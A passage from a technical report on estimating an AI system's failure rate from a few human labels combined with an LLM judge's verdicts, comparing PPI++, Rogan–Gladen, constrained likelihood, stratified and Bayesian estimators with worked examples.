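The running example's judge has a ρ of 0.58, which is above every threshold in the table, but weaker judges may fall below some of them. Chen and colleagues tested six combinations of match-up and judge on Chatbot Arena, and for three of them the estimated error rates imply a ρ of about 0.14. With 49 human labels, a ρ of 0.14 is just below the one-sample threshold and well below the cross-fitting one.

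The penalty for using a worthless judge is small. By the formulas of Mani and colleagues, cross-fitted PPI++ with such a judge is exactly as precise as m − 2 human labels alone. In the normal case, the one-sample version loses one label instead of two. But a judge that carries some information can do more damage than a worthless one if failures are rare. The exact formula gives these values for cross-fitted PPI++, measured in human labels:

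| Judge and failure rate | 20 labels are worth | 50 are worth | 100 are worth | Large-sample value of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless judge, any θ | 18 | 48 | 98 | 100 |
| 60% accurate on both classes, θ = 50% | 19 | 50 | 102 | 104 |
| Running example, θ = 20% | 23 | 67 | 142 | 150 |
| Same TPR and FPR, θ = 2% | 15 | 45 | 98 | 106 |

In the last row ρ is 0.25, so the normal-distribution rule predicts a gain with 50 labels, but the exact formula shows a loss until there are about 140. With so few failures, the estimated covariance depends on whether the judge happened to flag one or two particular responses. The thresholds are therefore too optimistic when failures are rare, and a developer should use the exact formula instead.

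To do that, the developer has to assume something about the judge. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing plausible ranges for the judge's flag rate and for the rates at which humans would fail flagged and passed responses, then calculating which method does best across those ranges. In their illustration, PPI++ was best throughout the ranges with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. Using the 20 labels to choose the method would bring back the original problem.

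### Why the interval is too narrow

When all the human labels are used both to choose λ and to estimate θ, the usual variance estimate is the human-only estimate minus Ĉ²/(mV). The subtracted term is never negative, so the reported interval is never wider than the human-only interval, even if the judge flags at random. A random judge's outputs will show some covariance with the human labels by chance, and the formula treats this as a reduction in variance. With 20 normally distributed labels and random predictions, the true variance is about 5% above the human-only variance, but the reported variance is on average about 5% below it.

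Mani and colleagues tested this on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. They repeatedly drew small labelled samples from a large dataset and used the full dataset's average as the truth. The predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. Even so, PPI++ needed about 10 labels without cross-fitting, and about 20 with it, to achieve a lower mean squared error than the human-only estimate. Under the normal-distribution rule, 4 and 8 labels would have been enough.

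At 20 labels, the one-sample PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only or cross-fitted intervals. When Mani and colleagues added noise to the predictions, both kinds of PPI++ interval widened, but only the cross-fitted ones widened enough to match the coverage of the human-only intervals.

Cross-fitting computes each half's weight from labels not used in that half's estimate. This makes the estimate exactly unbiased and stops chance covariance from making the fit look better than it is. But each weight comes from only half the labels, so the thresholds are higher. In the AlphaFold tests, the one-sample version usually had the lower mean squared error, so a developer who needs only a point estimate may reasonably prefer it. A developer who will report an interval or make a release decision should cross-fit.

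The one-sample version can also be slightly biased. For a yes-or-no judge, its average error is −λ*(1 − 2p)/m when the variance of the verdicts is taken from the judge-only set. In the running example, that is −0.002 with 100 labels and −0.011 with 20. An analyst can avoid this bias without splitting the data by using the average human label for each verdict, as in the earlier calculation of 0.215. That estimate is unbiased as long as the labelled set contains at least one flagged and one passed response, but its usual interval can be too narrow because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in those averages.

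### Dividing by an uncertain J

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a more serious problem, because its denominator, the estimated J, can be near zero. If a judge is 60% accurate on both classes, so that J = 0.2, and people have labelled 10 failures and 10 acceptable responses, the estimated J has a 12% chance of being exactly zero, which leaves the formula undefined. It has a further 13% chance of being negative, in which case a higher flag rate would imply a lower failure rate.

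Fiedler notes that this instability comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula, not from the estimation problem. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies on the human labels instead, while the Rogan–Gladen weight of 1/J grows without limit as J approaches zero. For Gemma 3's biology answers, where the estimated J was close to zero, Fiedler's Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

Fiedler also estimated how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B on those questions, using separate human labels for each model and Mistral Large as the judge. The true difference was 4.8 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The PPI++ interval was far narrower, from 6 to 24 points, and had the right sign, but it missed the true value. Falling back on the human labels limits the noise from a bad judge, but the estimate can still be wrong if those labels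 are unrepresentative by chance.

Even a moderate correction can leave a result too uncertain to support a main claim. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correcting each condition using its own estimated error rates reduced the difference to 3.2 points. The study's main rater, itself an LLM, had measured 7.0 points, and the corrected figure was hardly closer to that than the raw one. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, and the paper concludes that the correction cannot support a headline result.

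Resampling doesn't necessarily remove the false certainty of an estimated error rate of exactly 0 or 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* built its intervals by drawing new error rates from binomial distributions centred on the observed ones. That is reasonable when the judge has recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, but if it had recognised all 70, every simulated rate would also have been 1. The imaginary responses in the Lang–Reiczigel interval are a simple way to avoid this.

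### When the uncorrected judge is closer to the truth

An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one if it varies enough. Fiedler reports that Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, used an approximation and then simulations to show that the corrected estimate in disease surveys can have a higher mean squared error than the naive one.

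The running example shows how easily this happens. Suppose again that its error rates are correct, the true failure rate is 20% and judge labels are unlimited. The root mean squared error, in percentage points, is then:

| Estimate | 20 human labels | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Human-only | 8.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 12.6 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Cross-fitted PPI++ | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

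With 20 human labels, the naive estimate has the lowest error of the four estimates. Rogan–Gladen needs about 50 labels to match it, and by then the human labels alone give a lower error than either. The Rogan–Gladen figures use the large-sample variance, which probably understates the error at 20 labels, of which only about four would be failures.

This is a poor reason to report the naive estimate, because its interval would still almost never contain the true rate. The result also depends on the failure rate. At 30%, where false alarms and missed failures come closer to cancelling out, Rogan–Gladen would need about 160 labels to do better than the naive estimate.

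Lee and colleagues compare the two estimates by bias alone. For a judge with the same accuracy q on both classes and a labelled set split equally between them, the bias of the corrected estimate is approximately 2q/[m(2q − 1)²] times that of the naive one. The corrected estimate is therefore less biased when

m > 2q/(2q − 1)².

This takes about 5 labels for an 80% accurate judge, 30 for a 60% accurate judge and 110 for a 55% accurate judge. The condition is much weaker than it looks, because at a failure rate of 20%, the 80% accurate judge needs about 42 labels before the corrected estimate has the lower mean squared error.

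The approximation behind the condition is also least reliable near the threshold, so the condition is best read as a minimum. With a 60% accurate judge and 30 labels, the standard error of the estimated J is 0.18, nearly as large as J itself. The approximation assumes that errors in J are small, so it cannot describe this case well. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen was noticeably biased.

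### Two failures in a hundred

Suppose the running example's judge still has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15, but only 2% of responses fail. About 13% of random samples of 100 responses would then contain no failures, which leaves the Rogan–Gladen estimate undefined.

PPI++ gives a misleading answer here. All the human labels are 0, so their covariance with the judge's verdicts is 0, which makes the weight on the verdicts 0 and the estimate 0. The estimated variance is also 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Plain PPI avoids a zero-width interval because its variance includes the judge's false alarms, but its interval would be about 14 points wide. The most useful result from that sample is an exact interval from the human labels alone, which runs from 0 to 3.6%.

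Rogan–Gladen does little better on samples with one or two failures. Another 7% of samples contain failures, but the judge flagged none of them, so the estimated TPR is 0 and J is negative, or 0 if the judge also raised no false alarms. In total, about one sample in five gives no usable estimate of the TPR.

Knowing the TPR exactly would not help much, because nearly all of the judge's flags are false alarms. The FPR estimate, from about 98 acceptable responses, has a standard error of 3.6 points. After dividing by J, that error alone gives the estimated failure rate a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with a true rate of 2%. More than a third of the estimates would be negative. Setting those to zero would bias the results upward, to an average of about 3.3% by a normal approximation.

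A judge with a lower FPR would reduce the problem, but the team would have to confirm that the FPR is low enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a labeller that catches 90% of rule-breaking content and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, this labeller would overstate it by 90%. Confirming an FPR that low takes thousands of labels. If people check 100 acceptable items and find that the judge flagged none of them, the FPR could still be as high as 3%.

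Cross-fitting makes the shortage of failures worse. With 50 labels in each half, each half has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and a half with no failures sets the other half's weight to zero. Because random sampling finds so few failures, it makes sense to look for a better way to choose which responses people label.

### Choosing which responses to label

The validity of each estimate depends on what determines the choice. In this table, people choose at random within any group named, and "weights" means counting each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

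| Labelled responses | Human-only and PPI | Average human label per verdict | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Fixed numbers of failures and acceptable responses | Biased | Biased | Valid |
| Fixed numbers of flagged and passed responses | Valid with weights | Valid | Valid with weights |
| Other known, unequal chances, all above zero | Valid with weights | Valid with weights | Valid with weights |
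| Flagged responses only | Biased | Biased | Biased |

Lee and colleagues propose fixing the numbers of failures and acceptable responses. Their procedure starts with a pilot of 10 of each to get rough error rates. With failures as the positive class, it then aims for

acceptable/failures ≈ (1/p − 1)√[FPR/(1 − TPR)].

The rule assigns more labels to the group whose errors contribute more uncertainty to the estimate. In simulations with 200 labels, it gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

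The rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect and that the flag rate is close to the failure rate, but neither is true in the running example. For a true failure rate of 20%, the rule gives 31 failures and 69 acceptable responses out of 100. Minimising the variance directly gives 22 and 78, close to the 20 and 80 expected in a random sample. The Rogan–Gladen standard error would be 6.5 points with an equal split, 5.7 with the rule and 5.6 with a random sample. A random sample would also let the team use PPI++.

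Teams also don't know which responses are failures until people have labelled them. At a 2% failure rate, finding 10 failures for a pilot would take about 500 random labels, more than most teams' entire labelling budget. The method suits a team that already has an archive of labelled failures, provided that the judge catches archived failures at the same rate as failures in the new data.

Using the judge to find failures does not solve this for Rogan–Gladen. Suppose the team in the running example labels 50 flagged and 50 passed responses and computes the error rates without weights. Caught failures and false alarms are both over-represented, so the TPR averages 0.91 and the FPR averages 0.31. With a flag rate of 28%, these rates give an estimated failure rate of about −5%. Weighting the labels brings the rates back to 0.80 and 0.15.

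Averaging the human labels within each verdict needs no such correction, because choosing which responses to label by their verdict doesn't change the failure rate among flagged responses or among passed ones. Here, weighting those two rates by the shares of responses flagged and passed gives 0.28 × 0.571 + 0.72 × 0.056 = 0.20, however the labels are split between the two groups.

If the judge grades the pool first, the team can also avoid the loss of precision from estimating λ by labelling flagged and passed responses in the same proportions as in the pool, for instance 28% and 72%. The judge's flag rate is then the same in the labelled sample as in the pool, so every value of λ gives the same estimate, the plain average of the human labels. Its variance equals that of PPI++ with the ideal λ. In the running example, 20 labels chosen this way would give the same precision as about 30 random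 ones, compared with 23 under cross-fitting, and a worthless judge would not make the estimate less precise. The proportions cannot match exactly in so small a sample, but weighting the labels slightly unequally corrects for that.

When failures are rare, labelling more of the responses the judge flags makes the estimate more precise. At a 2% failure rate, 50 flagged and 50 passed responses would contain about five failures on average, compared with two in a random sample of 100. The estimate would be as precise as one from about 170 random human labels without a judge. PPI++ with a random sample of 100 would be equivalent to at most 106.

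The interval can still be too narrow. In 79% of such samples, people would find no failures among the 50 passed responses, and the ordinary variance formula would then give zero variance for the rate of missed failures. Yet finding none in 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% among passed responses. A team that has to show that the judge passes few failures should therefore label more of the passed responses and use exact binomial bounds.

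The team can also let a response's chance of being labelled depend on other features, such as the judge's confidence or the difficulty of the question. For this case, Chen and colleagues give the regression estimator described earlier, with each observed error divided by that response's chance of being labelled. The variance is lowest when that chance is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error.

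Giving some responses a very small chance of being labelled is risky, because any labels they do get carry very large weights. If a team gives responses that the judge confidently passes a 1-in-500 chance, and a human labels one of them a failure, that label adds about 500 failures to the estimated total, nearly a quarter of the running example's pool of 2,100. Setting a minimum chance for every response keeps a single label from dominating the estimate.

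Weights also matter when some responses count more than others, as when a platform wants the share of views, rather than posts, that go to harmful content. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, if the judge errs more often on widely seen posts, error rates from a convenient validation set will make the correction wrong. The analyst has to weight the TPR and FPR by views as well.

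Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, deliberately accept some bias when estimating how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. They argue that with few labels, low total error matters more than lack of bias. In their method, several other LLMs first score every item, and the judge's average agreement with those models is calculated over the whole pool. The method then draws 20 random subsets and calculates the same agreement within each. People label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the pool.

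Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human labels. It had the lower average error in about 84% of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller for deciding whether a judge was reliable enough to deploy, where its win rate was 65%.

These results measure the judge's agreement with people and provide little information about θ. A subset can match the pool's agreement between models and still contain too many or too few failures, particularly if the models all miss the same ones. The matching step also makes some responses more likely to be chosen than others. The method doesn't calculate how much more likely, so the analyst cannot weight the labels to correct for it. A team that needs both quantities could use Metric Match to compare candidate judges and then label a separate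 random sample to estimate the failure rate.

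## Adding bounds, priors and strata to a small sample

With a hundred human labels, most of the uncertainty in a corrected failure rate comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. A developer who already knows something about the judge might need fewer labels. This is the strongest argument for modelling the errors explicitly, because the developer can then use that knowledge in the calculation through TPR and FPR. How much the knowledge helps depends on its source.

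### Fitting the error model within bounds

Shen and colleagues start from the joint likelihood described earlier but restrict TPR and FPR to limited ranges, a method they call constrained maximum likelihood. In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, each range is a 75% credible interval of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the rate is given the human labels.

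In the running example, the judge caught 16 of the failures that people labelled and missed 4. With a uniform prior, these counts give the TPR a Beta(17, 5) distribution, whose middle 75% runs from 0.67 to 0.87. The 12 false alarms and 68 correct passes give the FPR a Beta(13, 69) distribution, whose middle 75% runs from 0.11 to 0.21.

The fitting method is projected gradient ascent. It starts from the labelled set's values, θ = 0.20, TPR = 0.80 and FPR = 0.15. At each step it calculates how fast the log-likelihood rises with each parameter, moves all three slightly in the direction that increases it, and resets any value outside its range to the nearest limit. The starting values fit the human labels exactly, so the first step depends entirely on the judge-only set. The judge flags 31% of responses in that set, compared with the predicted 28%, so the step raises θ, TPR and FPR in the proportions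 0.65 to 0.20 to 0.80. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the estimates settled after about 200 steps.

The unrestricted fit from earlier, with a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.17, is inside both ranges, so the bounds leave the estimate at 0.215. They would change it if the judge flagged more than about 37% or less than about 22% of the judge-only set. Chance alone would produce such a large gap between the two sets in roughly one sample in nine.

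Suppose the judge flagged 40%. Without bounds, the fit would account for many of the extra flags by raising the FPR to 0.23, giving an estimated failure rate of 0.259. With bounds, the FPR stops at 0.21 and the TPR at 0.87, so more of the extra flags have to be counted as real failures, and the estimate rises to 0.281.

### What it is worth to know the judge's error rates

To study the effect of bounds, Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the developer fixes TPR and FPR at assumed values and estimates only θ. If the assumed values are exactly right, the large-sample variance is

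Var(rates known) = [θ(1 − θ)/m] / (1 + nρ²/m),

where ρ² is again the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels. In the running example it is 0.335, so knowing both rates divides the human-only variance by 1 + 20 × 0.335 = 7.7. The standard error falls from the 0.033 of PPI++ to 0.014. People would have to label about 770 responses to get that precision without a judge.

If the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate is biased. Let δ_TPR and δ_FPR be the assumed rates minus the true ones. For small errors,

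bias ≈ −k[θ·δ_TPR + (1 − θ)·δ_FPR],

where k is 1.34 in the running example and approaches 1/J as the number of judge labels grows. The bracket is the amount by which the wrong rates distort the predicted flag rate. Errors in the two rates can cancel, for example if the assumed FPR is 0.02 too high and the assumed TPR is 0.08 too low.

More data does not remove this bias. If the developer fixes the TPR at 0.80 and the FPR at 0.15, the running example gives an estimate of 0.241. The estimate is 0.271 with an assumed FPR of 0.12 and 0.208 with 0.18. Each has a standard error of about 0.015, so changing the assumed FPR by 0.03 moves the estimate by about two standard errors.

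Fixing the TPR and FPR at assumed values lowers the mean squared error only if the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance. In the running example, an error of about 0.028 in the assumed FPR cancels the gain. The TPR can be wrong by about 0.11 before this happens, because it affects only the 20% of responses that are failures. At a failure rate of 2%, the limit for the FPR error falls to about 0.012, while almost any plausible TPR would be accurate enough. Shen and colleagues also conclude from their formula that developers estimating small failure rates need an accurate FPR above all.

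An accuracy of 0.028 is hard to reach. The 80 acceptable responses in the labelled set give the FPR a standard error of 0.04, and lowering it to 0.028 would take about 165 acceptable responses. Outside knowledge of the FPR therefore has to be as good as a separate study with more labelled acceptable responses than the developer has now. Such knowledge can replace new labels, but it usually comes from labels that somebody has already collected.

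The gain also disappears as the developer collects more labels, because the variance shrinks and the bias does not. With 20 judge labels for every human label, an assumed FPR that is wrong by 0.05 helps only up to about 31 human labels. The limit is about 190 human labels if the FPR is wrong by 0.02, and about 770 if it is wrong by 0.01.

### Bounds built from the same labels

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used outside bounds. In most of its experiments the ranges were centred on the judge's true error rates, which Shen and colleagues knew from the simulation or calculated from the full dataset. The constrained estimates had by far the lowest error of any practical method, but no real project would have had those bounds. (Other experiments borrowed the rates from a related dataset, which the next section discusses.)

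Building the ranges from the human labels avoids that objection, but the ranges then add no outside information. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the rates are fixed in advance, whereas these ranges depend on the same labels that the likelihood already uses.

Narrow bounds help only when they add new information. Suppose a developer made the bounds as narrow as possible by fixing both rates at their estimates from the labelled set. If those estimates were exact, the standard error would be 0.014. Because they come from 100 labels, it is actually about 0.051, which is worse than the 0.040 from the human labels alone. The unrestricted fit has a standard error of 0.033 because it allows for the uncertainty in both rates.

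The paper's own simulations are consistent with this. Shen and colleagues tested the 75% bounds with a failure rate of 50%, a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.10 and 10,000 judge labels. The table compares their results with the large-sample formulas for the other methods, as root mean squared errors in percentage points:

| Estimate | 25 human labels | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (formula) | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
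| PPI++ or unrestricted likelihood (formula) | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Bounds from the same labels (simulated) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Both rates known exactly (formula) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bounds make almost no difference here, while exact knowledge would reduce the error by a factor of five to ten.

When failures are rare, the method can do much worse than an estimate from the human labels alone. In a simulation with a failure rate of 2%, 100 human labels and a judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30, the method's root mean squared error was 4.8 points, while the human-only estimate's would have been 1.4. With a failure rate of 1% and a nearly perfect judge (TPR 0.99, FPR 0.01), the method's error was 7.7 points, against 1.0 for the human-only estimate.

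The average estimate in that last simulation was 1.8%, so most runs must have been reasonable and perhaps one in a hundred far too high. The gradient steps seem to have failed near the edge of the allowed range, because a hundred labels that are nearly all "acceptable" rule out a high failure rate. A developer can check for this by comparing the result with the average human label per verdict, which gives the unrestricted answer without any search.

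Shen and colleagues give no confidence interval for the failure rate, which is a serious gap for a release decision. The 95% intervals in their tables and plots measure simulation error, meaning how precisely the simulations estimate the method's average performance. An ordinary likelihood interval would be unreliable whenever a rate is at its bound. A developer could bootstrap the whole procedure, rebuilding the bounds for every resample, but would have no coverage results to rely on.

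### Results on toxic comments and unsafe responses

The real-data experiments used Jigsaw, Hate Speech Offensive and SafeRLHF, the same datasets as the certification tests by Feng and colleagues. On Jigsaw, Llama-3.1-8B was a good judge, with a TPR of about 0.94 and an FPR of about 0.05. On SafeRLHF, it caught 82% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones, while Qwen2.5-7B caught 98% and wrongly flagged 41%.

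Across the experiments, adding bounds reduced the mean squared error (MSE) by a small amount, at most about 9%, compared with methods that did not divide the data into groups. The main real-data comparisons used 1,000 simulated samples, and an MSE estimated from that many samples is uncertain by 4% or 5%, although running every method on the same samples would make the comparison more precise.

The larger gain came from a stratified version, which sorts responses into equally large groups, or strata, by the judge's confidence. It fits θ, TPR and FPR within each stratum and averages the estimated failure rates. The main version also assigns more human labels to strata expected to vary more. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest baseline, and the gains were largest when labels were fewest.

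Bounds and strata both contribute to that 30%, so it doesn't measure the value of an error model. PPI++ can use the same strata, and Shen and colleagues included a stratified version among their baselines. When they repeated the comparison with labels allocated in proportion to stratum size, their method still had a clear advantage on SafeRLHF, but on Jigsaw the differences between it and the other strong methods were smaller.

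The stratified PPI++ they tested estimates a separate weight λ in every stratum, which could explain part of its disadvantage. With 25 human labels and three strata, each weight depends on about eight labels. With so few labels, by the rule from Mani and colleagues, the correction helps in a stratum only if the correlation between verdicts and human labels there exceeds about 0.41. A fairer comparison would use a version of PPI++ that shares one weight across the strata or penalises large weights.

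### Judges that err more on some kinds of response

Strata help because a judge is usually more reliable on some questions than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a judge that can easily check an answer about the capital of France but not advice on cooking a hamburger. Their method divides the pool in advance, draws a separate random sample from each stratum, applies PPI++ to each with its own λ, and weights each result by its stratum's share of the pool. They prove that the interval is valid in large samples, with no assumptions about the judge. When the method estimates an average, the estimate's large-sample variance is never higher than with ordinary PPI++.

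Suppose half the responses in the running example are short and half are long, and 20% of each fail. On short responses the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. On long ones it has a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.25. The averages are still 0.80 and 0.15, so with 100 human labels and unlimited judge labels, ordinary PPI++ is about as precise as 150 human labels alone. Stratified PPI++ relies heavily on the judge for short responses and very little for long ones, which raises the equivalent number of human labels to about 174. If people label 36 short responses and 64 long ones, it rises to about 188.

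The same example shows a risk in assuming fixed values for the judge's TPR and FPR. If the share of long responses rose from 50% to 70%, the average TPR would fall to 0.74 and the average FPR would rise to 0.19, although the judge had not changed. An assumed FPR of 0.15 would then be wrong by 0.04, more than enough to cancel the benefit of assuming it. Separate rates for short and long responses would still be correct.

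Much of the benefit of stratifying comes from how the sample is chosen, before any correction. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of sampling and correction separately on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems from AttributedQA, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They sorted responses into ten bins by the judge's score, drew human labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the labels, weighting each bin by its size. This estimate doesn't use the judge's scores after sampling.

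On the preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without score bins than with them. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the judge's scores at random, the bins no longer helped, so the benefit came from the information in the scores. Then adding the best possible linear correction, chosen with knowledge of every human label, reduced the error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%. Corrections that had to learn their weights often didn't reduce the error at all. On the preference data, learning a separate weight for each bin increased the error by 2.7% to 8.6%, while sharing weights across bins increased it by at most about 1%.

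These experiments labelled a quarter of each pool, which came to between 162 and 717 labels. With fewer labels, ten bins can be too many. One dataset had four task types, so ten bins per type made 40 strata, and a budget of 100 labels left 30 of those strata with two labels each. Five bins per type worked better.

The results also help to explain why the error model still gained something from strata in Shen and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues group responses by predicted outcome, which already captures most of the information the judge can provide. If strata instead reflect only the judge's confidence, a confident flag and a confident pass can fall in the same stratum, so the verdict still adds plenty of information within it. A developer with judge scores should probably group by predicted outcome first and then consider whether any correction is worthwhile.

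Giving some strata extra labels is riskier. Liu and colleagues gave more labels to strata where the judge's probabilities implied more uncertainty about the human labels. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, by 49.5% in the best case, but increased it by 71.7% in the worst. In the worst case, the judge gave the answers in its top bin a probability close to 1 of being supported, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

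Another option is to learn the allocation from a pilot sample. A cautious version, which moved the learned allocation partway towards the judge's, beat the judge-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems but in only one of eight preference configurations. On AttributedQA, its ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. With tens of labels, proportional allocation across a few strata is safer.

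### Priors and penalties without an error model

Black-box methods can also become more stable in small samples. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) replace the usual variance formula with simulation. They give each unknown quantity a weak prior, draw 10,000 sets of plausible values given the data, calculate the failure rate for each set, and report the middle 95% of the results.

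One of Hofer and colleagues' estimates, for judges that give discrete verdicts, adds a prior to the earlier calculation, which used the human-labelled failure rate for each verdict. In the running example it gives about 0.218, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.29. They report that such estimates improve substantially on ordinary PPI when the judge's verdicts are discrete and uncalibrated, which is common with prompted LLMs.

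The prior matters more when failures are rare. Suppose 100 labelled responses contain no failures, the judge flagged 15 of them, and it flags 16% of the judge-only set. Ordinary PPI++ would give an interval from 0 to 0. The Bayesian interval runs from nearly zero to about 3.6%, close to the exact interval from the human labels alone. Its prior assumes only that failures are possible even when a small sample contains none, and it uses no knowledge of the judge.

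Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, address the noise in λ with Ridge-PPI, which treats λ as a regression slope and penalises large values. This is equivalent to adding a constant to the variance of the judge's verdicts in the denominator of λ. In the running example, a constant of 0.05 would lower λ from 0.49 to 0.39 and the estimate from 0.215 to 0.212. The penalty has a larger effect when the judge rarely flags a response. With 100 labels, one extra response that both the judge and a human call a failure changes the estimated covariance by about 0.01. If the judge flags 3% of responses, this extra response changes λ by about 0.34 without the penalty and 0.13 with it.

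Eyre and Madras found that Ridge-PPI, and a version that fits an S-shaped curve instead of a line, matched or beat both the human-only estimate and PPI++ in every setting on their research datasets. On three of those datasets, PPI++ had failed to beat the human-only estimate at several sample sizes. They also tested two subsets of a dataset of LLM refusals. PPI++ failed on the subset where the predictions varied half as much as in the other, as expected given the small denominator.

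Ridge-PPI and bounds built from the human labels both limit how far a noisy estimate can move the answer, and neither adds information about the judge. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a shared ridge correction added little once the sample was stratified by score.

### Priors on the average error or bounds on the two rates

A black-box method can also use outside knowledge. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) puts a prior on the judge's average error. It splits the permitted 5% chance of missing the true value between an ordinary interval for the average prediction and an interval for the average error, which is shorter when the observed error is close to what the prior predicts. Combining the two gives an interval for θ. The coverage guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, so a bad prior makes the interval wider but not invalid. With a heavy-tailed prior, the method returns to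 ordinary PPI when the observed error is far from what the prior predicts. Constrained likelihood has no such protection against wrong bounds.

Bounds on TPR and FPR can also be applied to PPI++ estimates. Suppose a developer has good reason to believe the TPR is between 0.78 and 0.82 and the FPR between 0.14 and 0.16. With a flag rate of 31%, the failure rate must then be between 0.227 and 0.266, apart from sampling error in the flag rate. The PPI++ estimate of 0.215 is below this range, so the developer can raise it to 0.227. Constrained likelihood with the same bounds gives 0.224. In the first version of their paper, Shen and colleagues tested this adjustment and found that it reduced the error of unrestricted estimates, but by less than constrained likelihood did.

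For a single dataset, then, knowing the average error can be as useful as knowing the two rates. The average error is the flag rate minus the failure rate, so the bounds above are equivalent to an average error between 0.044 and 0.083. Knowing that error exactly would help even more than knowing both rates, because the only remaining uncertainty would be the flag rate's standard error of 0.010.

The difference appears when the failure rate changes. Suppose the developer improves the system and the judge now flags 16% of responses. The bounds on TPR and FPR imply a failure rate between 0 and 3%. The old range for the average error implies a rate between 8% and 12%, because using it assumes that the judge misses as many failures as before, when there are now far fewer to miss. A prior centred on zero would be even further off, since this judge's average error is about 0.14 at a failure rate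 of 2%. Bounds on TPR and FPR are therefore the better way to record what a developer knows about a judge, provided that both rates are the same on the new system's responses as on the old ones.

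## Reusing human labels for another model or dataset

So far, this report has assumed that people label a random sample of the same responses whose failure rate the developer wants to know. But a developer who releases a new version every month may not want to pay for a hundred new labels each time. A cheaper option is to have the judge grade the new version's responses and correct the result with last month's labels. Whether this works depends on what has changed since then, and black-box and error-rate methods differ most in which changes they still work under.

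### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues list what each method needs to be the same in the old labelled data and the new data:

| Estimate | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Human-only | The failure rate, θ |
| PPI | The judge's average error, p − θ |
| Regression estimator | The failure rates among flagged and among passed responses, μ(1) and μ(0) |
| Rogan–Gladen | TPR and FPR |

PPI++ has the same requirement as the regression estimator because the two are equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts. A change in the failure rate alone shifts the judge's average error, and for an imperfect judge it generally shifts μ(1) and μ(0) too.

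Suppose half of the old labelled responses are failures, perhaps because the team collected them to study the judge's mistakes, but only 20% of the new responses are. Without sampling noise, the running example's judge (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.15) would flag 47.5% of the labelled set, so its average error there would be −0.025. It would flag 28% of the new responses. PPI would then estimate a failure rate of 0.28 + 0.025 = 0.305, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct rate, (0.28 − 0.15)/0.65 = 0.20.

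Now suppose the labelled responses come from a model that fails 20% of the time, and the new ones come from a second model with the same failure rate. The second model writes in a style that the judge often mistakes for failure, which raises the judge's FPR to 0.25. The judge flags 36% of the new responses. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.36 − 0.15)/0.65 = 0.32, and PPI gives 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28.

| Estimate (true rate 0.20) | Failure rate falls from 50% to 20% | FPR rises from 0.15 to 0.25 |
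|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Human-only, from old labels | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| PPI++ | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| PPI | 0.305 | 0.28 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The four estimates that use human labels rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Each of them is the human failure rate in the labelled set plus λ times the gap between the judge's two flag rates, as an earlier section showed. With old labels, the bias is therefore

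(1 − λJ)(θ_old − θ_new) + λ[θ_new·ΔTPR + (1 − θ_new)·ΔFPR],

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the new rates minus the old ones, and J comes from the old data. The first term is the bias from a change in the failure rate. It disappears only at λ = 1/J, the Rogan–Gladen weight. The second term is the bias from a change in the judge's error rates. It grows with λ, so it is largest for Rogan–Gladen. No choice of λ protects against both changes.

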